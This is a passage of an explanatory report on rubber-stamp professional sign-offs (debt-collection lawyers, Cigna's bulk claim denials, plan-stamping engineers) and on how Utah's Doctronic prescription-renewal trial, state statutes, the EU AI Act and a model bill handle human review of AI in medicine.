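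This is very similar to a doctor approving AI drafts. The judge found that the firm had broken the federal law against misleading debt collection, because a lawyer's signature implies that a lawyer has considered the case. He did not object to automation, and he accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review a lawyer owes, but he wrote that "a four-second scan is not it". The federal consumer finance regulator and the FTC filed a brief supporting his conclusion, according to the CFPB's *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*. A later ruling held that the lack of real involvement by a lawyer was itself a concrete injury to Bock, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports.

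The ruling matters for AI because Bock only had to show that nobody had properly reviewed the complaint, not that it was wrong, and the firm's own log was enough to prove that. A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that a careless approval injured him, which is much harder.

An even larger operation, the Georgia firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, filed over 350,000 collection suits between 2009 and 2013 with only eight to 16 lawyers, who rarely spent more than a minute on each, according to the CFPB's complaint as summarised by JD Supra. One lawyer signed more than 130,000 suits in two years, or roughly 260 every working day. The firm often dropped suits when debtors contested them. It dropped over 40,000 in Georgia between 2009 and 2014, and the CFPB believed it often did so because it couldn't prove its claims.

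In December 2015 the firm and its three main partners agreed to pay a $3.1 million penalty. That is less than $9 for each suit filed in those five years, or about three minutes of a lawyer's time at the rate used in the model. The penalty came years after the firm had earned its fees, and most firms could expect never to pay one. The settlement did more to address the underlying problem by barring the firm from suing unless a lawyer had reviewed specific documents about the debt and recorded the review.

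These licensed lawyers had passed the bar examination and signed under a rule requiring a reasonable inquiry, yet they approved complaints at a rate comparable to the robo-signers'. Regulators and a debtor brought the cases under consumer protection law, and neither case put a law licence at risk.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer denies it on medical grounds. These doctors, called medical directors, work for the insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had found a way to make this review almost free.

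Cigna's system, PXDX, relies on a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each diagnosis. The software flags a claim when the test or treatment isn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis, and a medical director signs off on the refusals in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 in the first two months of that year. Another, who had since left, said it took ten seconds to submit 50. Doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

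PXDX is a lookup table, far simpler than a language model, but the economics would be the same with AI. An ordinary refusal passed through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. Cigna added a nerve test to the PXDX list after estimating in 2014 that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A full review would have cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctors hardly looked at the claims.

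In the model, the signer's side loses money whenever she misses an error. Cigna had a weaker incentive to catch errors, because an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which only such a test could have revealed. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

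Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He thought having doctors check each one by hand would only make medicine more expensive. He has a point if the list is accurate, because a doctor adds little to the finding that a code is missing. In that case, though, Cigna could have called the decision automatic and published how often it was wrong. Instead, it had a reason under state law to send patients a letter with a doctor's signature, and it did so.

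Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PXDX speeds up payment of properly coded claims and that nobody is refused care, since the review happens after treatment. Cigna also disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, according to *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides of a California lawsuit summarised their positions. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy before agreeing to refuse a claim.

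The court dismissed the patients' main claim in March 2025. According to Cigna, it did so because nothing in their insurance plans guaranteed payment or ruled out such a system. Two claims survived. One is that Cigna broke its duty to run the plans in its members' interests. The other relies on a California statute that reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed professionals, so the case may eventually show how much a doctor has to do before a court accepts that she made the decision. *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, two named patients remained in the case, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut, but neither had reached trial more than three years after leaked records exposed the practice.

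### Engineers and architects who stamp other people's plans

Plan stamping means putting a professional seal on drawings that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised, and licensing boards treat it as misconduct. Hawaii's licensing board for engineers and architects explains in its *Notice Regarding "Plan Stamping"* (2025) that supervision requires the engineer either to have direct control and detailed professional knowledge of the work, or to substantially redraw or recalculate the plans herself. The second option would let an engineer seal a design that AI produced without her, but she would have to redo much of the work, which would use up most of the saving from using AI.

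The fines are small compared with what an engineer can save by skipping supervision. An engineer who earns $180 an hour saves $1,800 by skipping ten hours of it. Hawaii's board can fine a licence holder between $500 and $1,000 per violation, though each day counts separately and the board can also revoke the licence. PDH-Pro's *A Tough Lesson* describes a Kentucky engineer who sealed a plan by a drafting technician who didn't work under him. The engineer had not heard of the project until someone asked him to sign it. His penalty, a $5,000 fine and a 60-hour ethics course, would deter an engineer who expected to be caught.

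Boards often learn by accident that a professional sealed plans without properly reviewing them. Hawaii's board has no power to investigate and relies on a separate state office, which takes complaints from the public. In Minnesota, a second engineer inspected a homeowner's roof after it was damaged. According to State of Minnesota records, the plans for the roof's solar panels showed no sign that the first engineer had checked whether it could bear their weight. In New York, the architect of record for a 642-foot hotel admitted that he had never seen the building plans that carried his seal. His seal was also on plans for another hotel and a pair of residential towers by the same developer. New York Construction Report credits the discovery to the *New York Times*, and city projects came under investigation as a result.

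New York City also has a rare measurement of how often sign-offs fail. The city lets architects and engineers certify that their own plans meet the building code, so they can get a permit without a full official examination. It used to audit a random 20% of these plans each year. Of 600 permits for new buildings that it audited in 2006, 41% led to a notice that the city might revoke the permit, and the share rose to 51% in 2007, according to Architectural Record. A notice doesn't mean that a building was unsafe, since the fault could be a missing document. The designers were certifying their own work, so they should have known it better than someone who approves a machine's draft. Even so, the city found faults in around half of the certifications it audited, and it would not have known about them without random audits.

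### Supervision for a fee

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Many American states let them work independently, but others require a written agreement with a doctor, who is supposed to review some of their work. Tennessee has required the doctor to review at least 20% of the charts every 30 days. Companies now match nurse practitioners with doctors who take on this role for a monthly fee, commonly several hundred dollars or more. The doctor may live hundreds of miles away and never meet the nurse practitioner.

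A doctor who supervises for a flat fee earns more per hour by doing less. Suppose she receives $600 a month to supervise a nurse practitioner who sees 400 patients. Reading 20% of the charts means reading 80. If her time is worth $3 a minute, the fee covers two and a half minutes per chart, with nothing left over for phone calls. If she reads none, she still earns $600. Many nurse practitioners do good work without supervision, so her absence often harms nobody, but in those cases patients are paying for a signature they don't need.

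In July 2023 a woman died after an intravenous infusion at a spa in Texas. The state medical board suspended the licence of the spa's medical director, a doctor who had not been there. The board could act because the death had drawn attention to the arrangement. It is unlikely to contact a doctor who supervises a spa in name only if nobody dies there.

Payment can discourage review even more directly. Federal prosecutors said that Done, an online clinic for attention deficit disorder, paid its prescribers by the number of patients who received prescriptions and paid nothing for follow-up visits. Every prescriber held a licence. In November 2025 a jury convicted the company's founder and its clinical president of illegally distributing stimulants. Malpractice suits and complaints to licensing boards had not stopped the business, perhaps because most patients were getting the prescriptions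 they wanted.

### Review times for AI drafts

Few clinics or law firms publish figures on how long professionals spend approving AI drafts, and most of what is known comes from research pilots. In a 2024 study at the University of California, San Diego, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors with access to AI-drafted replies to patients' messages spent about 22% longer reading the messages and no less time replying. These doctors did not rush, but they were writing to their own patients, could ignore the drafts, and had no target for how many to approve.

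The bulk signers at the banks, the law firms and Cigna worked under different conditions. Someone else had prepared the documents, the signers had no relationship with the people affected, and most of those people never objected. A doctor hired by an online pharmacy to approve renewals for strangers in several states is in much the same position. The pilots are therefore a poor guide to how she will behave, and the debt collection lawyers are probably a better one.

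A reviewer's pay may be the best clue to how long she spends on each approval. If a pharmacy pays her $1 per approval and she could earn $180 an hour elsewhere, she has to approve one every 20 seconds to earn as much, even if the pharmacy tells her to read every blood test. The pharmacy can see how long she takes from the software's log. The law firm Pressler and Pressler had such a record for every lawsuit it filed, and the record became public only because one debtor sued.

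## Utah's trial of prescription renewals without a doctor's approval

An online pharmacy that pays $1 per approval still has to find a doctor who will accept the money, but Utah is testing whether a company can eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, a New York start-up whose chatbot decides whether a renewal is appropriate. Doctronic charges $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). For now a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, but the trial is designed to remove that approval in stages.

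### The sandbox and the rules it set aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. Through a regulatory sandbox, the office can set aside a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, which in medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. A first agreement can last up to 12 months and is mainly meant to test whether the rule should change.

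The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's agreement, which all parties had signed by 24 October 2025. The licensing division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company kept to the agreed procedures and list of medicines. It made a similar promise to doctors who are named as the prescriber on a renewal but have no other part in it and no contact with the patient. The software is also exempt from the requirement that telehealth services keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The agreement doesn't limit patients' right to sue.

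### How a renewal works

The patient verifies their identity, photographs their pill bottle, and answers questions about their condition, side effects and other medicines. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a national network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor, which the company calls escalation. The software is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

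The list contains about 190 medicines. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but this is doubtful. The original list includes lisinopril, losartan and spironolactone, which treat high blood pressure and can raise potassium, so doctors normally check the blood of patients who take them. The man with the failing kidneys could have used this service. The chatbot would have asked whether he had had his blood tests, but he may not have known the results.

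### Which phase applies

Under the original agreement, doctors would review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Doctors would then review only 5 to 10% of the software's renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase by requiring 250 renewals for each group of medicines, so renewals of allergy tablets no longer count towards the total for blood thinners. The AI office must also approve the move to the second phase, when doctors review renewals after the pharmacy receives them.

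*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the trial was still in phase one on 4 November 2026. Phase one probably still applies in December, although Perrone reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Low demand may be one reason for the delay. The software had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250. The agreement's 12 months ended in October, and it isn't clear whether the state has formally extended it.

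### The results so far

The state published the first figures in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

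At those rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 that the software would renew but the doctor would not, at least not yet. In phase one the doctor can stop all 65, but in phase three nearly all would go straight to the pharmacy. Many of those renewals might be harmless. Doctronic rated the early disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

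Doctronic has since announced 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data the company had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the data, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, and both reviewing doctors disagreed with it on 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up over 2% of them.

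These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is about a quarter, not 72%, perhaps because many requests ended before the software made any recommendation. The rise in agreement from 91% to 97% may not mean that the software improved, because counting a disagreement only when two doctors reject a renewal, if that is what the company does, would raise the rate by itself. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

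### What agreement shows about safety

In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation for the medical board, the state's AI office reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, which is about as well as any system could be expected to do on this measure. Such high agreement is some evidence that the software behaves like an ordinary doctor and doesn't often make obvious mistakes.

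But the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information didn't include the man's potassium result, a doctor would approve renewing his tablets, and the error would count as a success. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may also defer to it. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and urged it to oppose automatic renewals until independent evidence supports them.

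The samples are also too small to reveal rare, serious errors. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, a sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none, and a sample of 1,250 has a 29% chance. Requiring 250 in each group helps because it increases the total. The claim of no adverse events is weaker still, since the company only has to report injuries it knows about, and a patient may never connect a heart attack with a renewal.

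Utah's terms for Doctronic listed agreement rates as a benchmark but set no minimum. The state's later terms for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, require agreement rates above 98% in the first phase and above 99% in the second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's early rate of 91% would not have met either requirement.

### The medical board's objection

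Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because the patient may have side effects or be taking a new drug that interacts with the one being renewed. Without one, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

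The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the trial and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data but reminded it that its role was advisory. The board therefore could not stop Doctronic the way North Carolina's surveying board had stopped Michael Jones.

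The state's reply defended phase one well, but the board mainly objected to renewals without a doctor's decision, which come later. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the trial's methods might produce poor data while putting patients at risk, and that the state should suspend and redesign it (KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*).

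All 11 signers were doctors or physician assistants, whose professions stand to lose work to the software, but their expertise was useful. About two weeks after rejecting the suspension, the AI office proposed changes in response to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to require recent blood tests for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Flecainide has since come off the list. According to Perrone, none of the office's five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor.

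### Access and cost

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that supporters expect the service to save patients time and money, especially in rural areas with few doctors. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The AI office's memorandum also cites an estimate that links failure to take prescribed medicine to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But many patients who don't take their medicine forget it or dislike the side effects, and easier renewals won't help them. About three months into the trial, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

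The office's better argument is that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board implied. A doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of renewals with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill, usually up to 30 days' supply, without the prescriber's permission. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects and new medicines could be more thorough than either. But the office conceded that a patient's records matter most in long-term illness. It decided against requiring access to those records because this would exclude people who have no regular doctor. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

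The $4 price also makes careful review hard to sustain. If a doctor's time costs $3 a minute, as in the earlier model, $4 pays for 80 seconds and leaves nothing for the software. A three-minute review would cost $9. If doctors reviewed only 10% of renewals for three minutes each, the average cost would fall to 90 cents per renewal. Doctronic therefore has a financial reason to leave phase one, and to keep reviews short until it does. The agreement requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the software, but doesn't specifically require data on how long they spend on each case.

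### Who would answer for a wrong renewal

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can identify the doctor, her licensing board and her insurer. In August 2026, Jaiswal and three colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that automated renewal spreads responsibility much more widely. According to Nonalgorithmic, they name the developer, the pharmacy, the AI office, a doctor who checked only earlier patients' renewals, and the patient, who agreed to the company's terms of service.

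Doctronic once stated in those terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and it limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A man who could never work again after his heart stopped would have been entitled to $200. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the damages limit for renewals, and it now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But the August article described terms in which Doctronic capped damages, denied any doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration, with a private arbitrator instead of a court. The article may describe an older version, or the company may not have made all the changes.

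Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, said courts have not worked out how liability applies to such systems, mostly because nobody has asked them to (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). The man might also struggle to prove what happened. Doctronic promised to log every decision the software makes, but the state waived the company's duty to give him a medical record.

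Under the agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, although the AI office reassures the public that a licensed doctor's name on every renewal means an accountable practitioner stands behind it. In phase three, a doctor who had never seen the man's case would be named on his prescription without risking her licence, though he could still sue her. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is much easier than revoking a doctor's licence. The possibility of termination gives the company something to lose, but it doesn't personally threaten anyone who could have opened the blood test.

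### Stricter terms for newer trials

Utah has learned from some of these problems while extending its trials to riskier work. In October 2026 it approved Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, through a service that starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This was one of three new trials that could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

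Two doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions at first. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after the doctors have agreed with the software in at least 95% of hundreds of cases, and only if the software never missed a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. A severe injury would return the service to full human review. Companies must also have insurance or set aside their own money to cover AI errors before they enrol a patient. Mello had warned that approving one limited use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone intended. Legislators elsewhere have gone further and introduced bills to license AI medical services.

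### The four tests in each phase

The table applies the four tests of a sign-off to Doctronic's trial.

| Test | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and information | Qualified doctor, who may not see blood tests but can ask for them | The same, but after the pharmacy has the renewal | No doctor sees 90 to 95% of routine renewals |
| Time | Unknown, and the fee pays for little | Unknown | None for most renewals |
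| Power to refuse | Yes | Too late to stop the renewal being sent | Only in escalated cases |
| Something to lose | Her licence, and a possible lawsuit | Probably the same, if she reviews carelessly | The company's agreement; the named doctor's licence is protected |

Phase one comes closest to passing, and the doctors' requests for more information show that they use their power to refuse. In phase two, a doctor who notices a problem while reviewing a prescription that has already gone out can still telephone the patient, but she has to do it quickly. The man's heart stopped a week after his renewal, so a review at the end of the month would have been too late for him. State officials have said that the review must happen soon after the prescription goes out.

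The monthly checks in phase three can show that the software is getting worse, but they won't protect most patients because they cover only 5 to 10% of renewals. At the rate of the first nine months, that would be three to seven renewals a month, too few to detect anything but a very common error. The sample would grow if more people used the service.

The pharmacist would then be the only licensed person to see every renewal before the patient takes the drug. She knows which other medicines her pharmacy has dispensed to him, and she can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic doctor. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that pharmacists can also measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, which the chatbot can't do. But the agreement doesn't require them to, and they usually have no access to the patient's potassium result either.

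## How legislatures are keeping, loosening or replacing the human requirement

Utah set its rules aside for one company under a temporary agreement. A state that wants to permanently allow or ban prescription renewals by AI usually has to change its statutes. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, Tanner reports, and by the end of July governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them. Some recent laws reserve work for licensed humans. In the opposite direction, the most ambitious proposal would license companies whose AI treats patients on its own. No state has tried that, but many have let nurses do work they once reserved for doctors.

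### Nurses who took over doctors' work

States almost never repeal licensing laws, but they often change which licence holders may do a task. Nurse practitioners, for example, once needed a doctor's supervision nearly everywhere. More than half of American states now let them work independently. Supporters of this change argued that rural areas were short of doctors and that nurses cost less. Supporters of AI now make the same arguments.

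Nurse practitioners have had good results in routine care. In a trial published in 2000, Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to a nurse practitioner or a doctor with the same authority. After six months the two groups were about equally healthy, and patients with high blood pressure had slightly lower readings if they saw a nurse practitioner. In 2016 Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that a child's routine check-up cost 3 to 16% less where nurse practitioners had more independence, with no change in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell found in 2019 that mental health improved after states let nurse practitioners prescribe independently, especially in areas with few psychiatrists.

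Evidence from emergency care is a reason for caution about going further based on those results. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied veterans' emergency departments, where a patient's arrival time partly determined whether a nurse practitioner or a doctor treated them. Nurse practitioners kept patients about 11% longer than doctors did, and their patients had about 20% more preventable hospital stays. However, performance varied so much within each profession that many nurse practitioners did better than many doctors.

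Medicare requires a doctor to supervise nurse anaesthetists, but since 2001 a state's governor has been able to opt out by writing to the federal government. About half the states have done so. A 2010 study by Brian Dulisse and Jerry Cromwell, paid for by the nurse anaesthetists' own association, found that deaths and complications had not risen in the 14 states that opted out by 2005. A 2017 study by Eric Sun and colleagues, one of whom worked for the anaesthesiologists' society, found that opting out had not given Medicare patients better access to surgery.

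The AMA says the same about nurse practitioners. *Just what the doctor ordered* (Saleh, 2023) cites AMA data showing that a wider scope of practice doesn't improve access in rural areas. One likely reason is that nurses, like doctors, often prefer to live in cities. This objection is much weaker against software, which patients can use anywhere with a decent internet connection.

This history is also less encouraging for AI because a licensed person remains involved. When a state frees a nurse practitioner from a doctor's supervision, she still examines the patient and can still lose her licence. The studies suggest that the supervising doctor's signature often added little to a competent professional's work, but they can't show what happens when no licensed person is involved.

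### Who gets licensing laws changed

The strength of each side's lobby affects these decisions along with the evidence. A 2017 study by Benjamin McMichael found that states where doctors' groups spent more on politics were more likely to keep their restrictions on nurse practitioners and physician assistants, while states where hospitals spent more were more likely to relax them. Hospitals employ these workers, so they gain when the workers can do more. The link doesn't prove that the spending shaped the laws, but it fits the finding by Carollo and colleagues that new licences tend to follow new professional associations.

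Hospitals would also save money if AI could work without a doctor, so they might side with the AI companies. But a hospital can already have AI write the drafts and a doctor approve them, which most doctors' groups accept. If both lobbies accept a signature that takes a few seconds, legislators will face little pressure to require a longer review or to abolish the signature, even though neither lobby argues for nominal review.

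The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that regulations last longest when they are supported both by people who profit from them and by people who believe in them. He called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Doctors who want to protect their incomes could form a similar alliance with patients who want a human to look after them. AI companies could ally with patients who can't get an appointment.

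### States that require a licensed human

The state laws differ greatly in what they require the human to do. AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes those passed in the first eight months of 2025, and the table compares seven of them.

| State law | Work covered | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurance denials on medical grounds | A medical director reviews each denial individually and doesn't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
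| Texas SB 815 | Insurance denials | An automated system may not make the decision, even in part |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Insurance decisions to deny, delay or change care | AI may not be the sole basis for the decision |
| Maryland HB 820 | Insurance decisions | AI may not replace a health professional's judgement, and insurers report quarterly whether they used it in denials |
| Texas SB 1188 | Diagnosis and treatment | The practitioner reviews all records made with AI and tells patients about its use |
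| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapy | A licensed professional conducts the therapy and approves any treatment plan AI writes |
| Nevada's 2025 law | Mental health care | AI may not provide care that would require a professional |

Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. Nebraska's law would do little to stop an insurer that worked this way, because the insurer could cite the doctor's click as a second basis for the decision. Arizona's law would be harder to satisfy, because a doctor who submits 50 denials at once hasn't reviewed them individually, and one who reads only the software's reason is relying on its recommendation. But Arizona's law sets no minimum time and doesn't specify which records the doctor must open, so an insurer could defend a ten-second review.

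Texas has the strictest wording for insurers. It bars software from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" but still allows AI for administrative support. If software sorts a claim as a likely denial and a doctor then denies it, the insurer will call the sorting administrative, and the patient will say the software partly made the decision. The Texas insurance commissioner can audit and inspect these tools, and an auditor could check how often doctors disagree with the software. Maryland's quarterly figures will show which insurers use AI but not how long their doctors spend reviewing claims.

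The AMA wants this protection extended, and in June 2026 it adopted a policy against substituting AI for a doctor's review in coverage decisions. In *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard of the Texas Medical Association argues that a doctor must be "actively engaged" in any clinical decision. A good law would have to ensure this, but none of the insurance laws in the table defines active engagement.

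In clinical care, Texas requires a practitioner to review every record made with AI, and the state medical board sets the standard for that review. The board can therefore make the duty strict or easy without new legislation. For example, it could require a doctor to open the latest blood test before approving a prescription renewal. If it requires her only to read the record, the review won't help the man with the failing kidneys, because his potassium result isn't in it.

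Illinois went further and barred therapists from letting AI talk to clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. The governor signed the law in August 2025, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. But therapists may still let AI write a treatment plan if they review and approve it, so this part of the law has the same weakness as other sign-off requirements. The law also exempts physicians, including psychiatrists.

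The strongest argument for these bans is that someone in a mental health crisis may not notice bad advice, while a therapist can see that a client is getting worse. But the bans will also leave some people who would have used a machine with no help. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, much more than in the group still waiting for access. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages, so the trial doesn't show that it is safe without supervision, but the results suggest that a complete ban could deprive people of effective treatment.

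Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. It also gives companies that meet certain conditions a defence against liability. California's governor vetoed SB 903, a bill with much the same aim as the laws that keep a human in charge. The same chatbot can therefore be legal in Utah and count as unlicensed therapy in Nevada. Neither state's law does much to regulate general chatbots that aren't sold as therapists, even when people use them to discuss their depression.

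### Europe's competent overseer

The European Union's AI Act addresses the quality of human review more directly than most of these state laws. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

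None of these people needs a licence under the act. A hospital could appoint an experienced nurse or an engineer, although national laws would still limit prescribing to the professions that may do it now. The act explicitly covers two of the four tests of a sign-off, competence and the power to refuse, and it covers time only indirectly, through the duty to provide support. Under the act, the overseer has no licence to lose, but a company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

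A doctor who has eight seconds to review each draft would still satisfy a state law that requires only a licensed doctor's approval. Under the European act, a regulator could ask whether her employer made effective oversight possible. That is a better test, because the employer sets her targets. But the act's terms are vague, and nobody has yet established how many drafts an hour would be too many.

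The rule also covers only high-risk systems. These include many AI systems used as medical devices, in hiring and by courts, but generally not software that helps a private lawyer draft a brief. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 14 is therefore not yet in effect for most professionals, and there is no evidence yet on whether it makes reviewers more careful.

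### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute has drafted a model bill that would remove the need for a human to decide each case. The first version, *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), appeared in January. The August version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed by the state to treat patients through AI. At the highest level of autonomy, the company's software could diagnose patients and prescribe any drug except controlled substances, with no human involved in the individual case.

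A company would apply to a state official, who has 30 days to check that the application is complete and normally another 90 days to decide. If the official misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. This automatic licence lasts 90 days or until the official decides, whichever comes first. An ordinary provisional licence lasts two years, during which the state can limit the number of patients or require doctors to review some cases. To get a full licence, the company must show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty.

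Few doctors have had to prove anything like that. Once a doctor passes her examinations, she may practise for 40 years without anyone measuring her results. Under the model act, the company would have to report its performance every year, and the official could suspend the licence if the results got worse.

The act also gives an injured patient someone to sue. If he reasonably relies on the service, the company owes him the duties of a health care provider. It must post a bond of at least $50,000 and carry malpractice insurance comparable to that of human specialists. The act's example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. The Cicero Institute's best argument is that consumer apps already give medical advice with no such protection, so the choice is between regulated and unregulated AI. The man with the failing kidneys would be better off with an insured company that owes him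 a duty than with a chatbot whose terms of service disclaim one.

Several other provisions make the company less answerable than this suggests:

- During the provisional period, a cap limits damages for pain and other non-economic harm unless the company was at least grossly negligent. The man could still recover his lost wages in full.
- The doctor whom the company names as medical director oversees its safety procedures without approving individual treatments, and she isn't automatically liable for the AI's output.
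- The company must keep a record of each version of its software for two years. Patients in some states have longer than that to sue, so the company could delete the evidence before a case began. It also needn't keep the parts it can't access, such as a language model it rents from another company.
- No other licensing board may restrict the use of a licensed AI service, so a medical board couldn't discipline doctors merely for relying on one.

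The insurance could also run out. Software can repeat one mistake with thousands of patients before anyone notices, whereas a careless doctor usually harms one at a time. If an update injured 20 patients with claims worth $500,000 each, the total of $10 million would far exceed $3 million of cover. The act tells applicants to consider the number of patients, so a state could require more cover.

Tightening the rules later would be hard. An official who wants to restrict what AI providers may do needs the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, or six members. Four seats go to people with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety, and those four together could block any new restriction, even if every doctor and nurse on the board supported it. The official would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and the act presumes that AI services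 are authorised until someone identifies such a risk. The institute says these rules prevent doctors from using safety as an excuse to keep out competitors, as the dentists in North Carolina did. But the act does far more to protect AI companies, which also have a financial interest, than to guard against them.

Revoking a company's licence would also be a bigger step than revoking a doctor's. Perhaps 2,000 patients need a new doctor when a board suspends one, but if the state closed a service with 300,000 patients, there might be nobody to take them on, particularly in the rural areas the act is meant to help. The company must have a plan for transferring patients' data within 72 hours, but patients would still need someone to treat them. A regulator might therefore hesitate to revoke the licence of the company that patients depend on most.

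### Defeat in Idaho and Iowa

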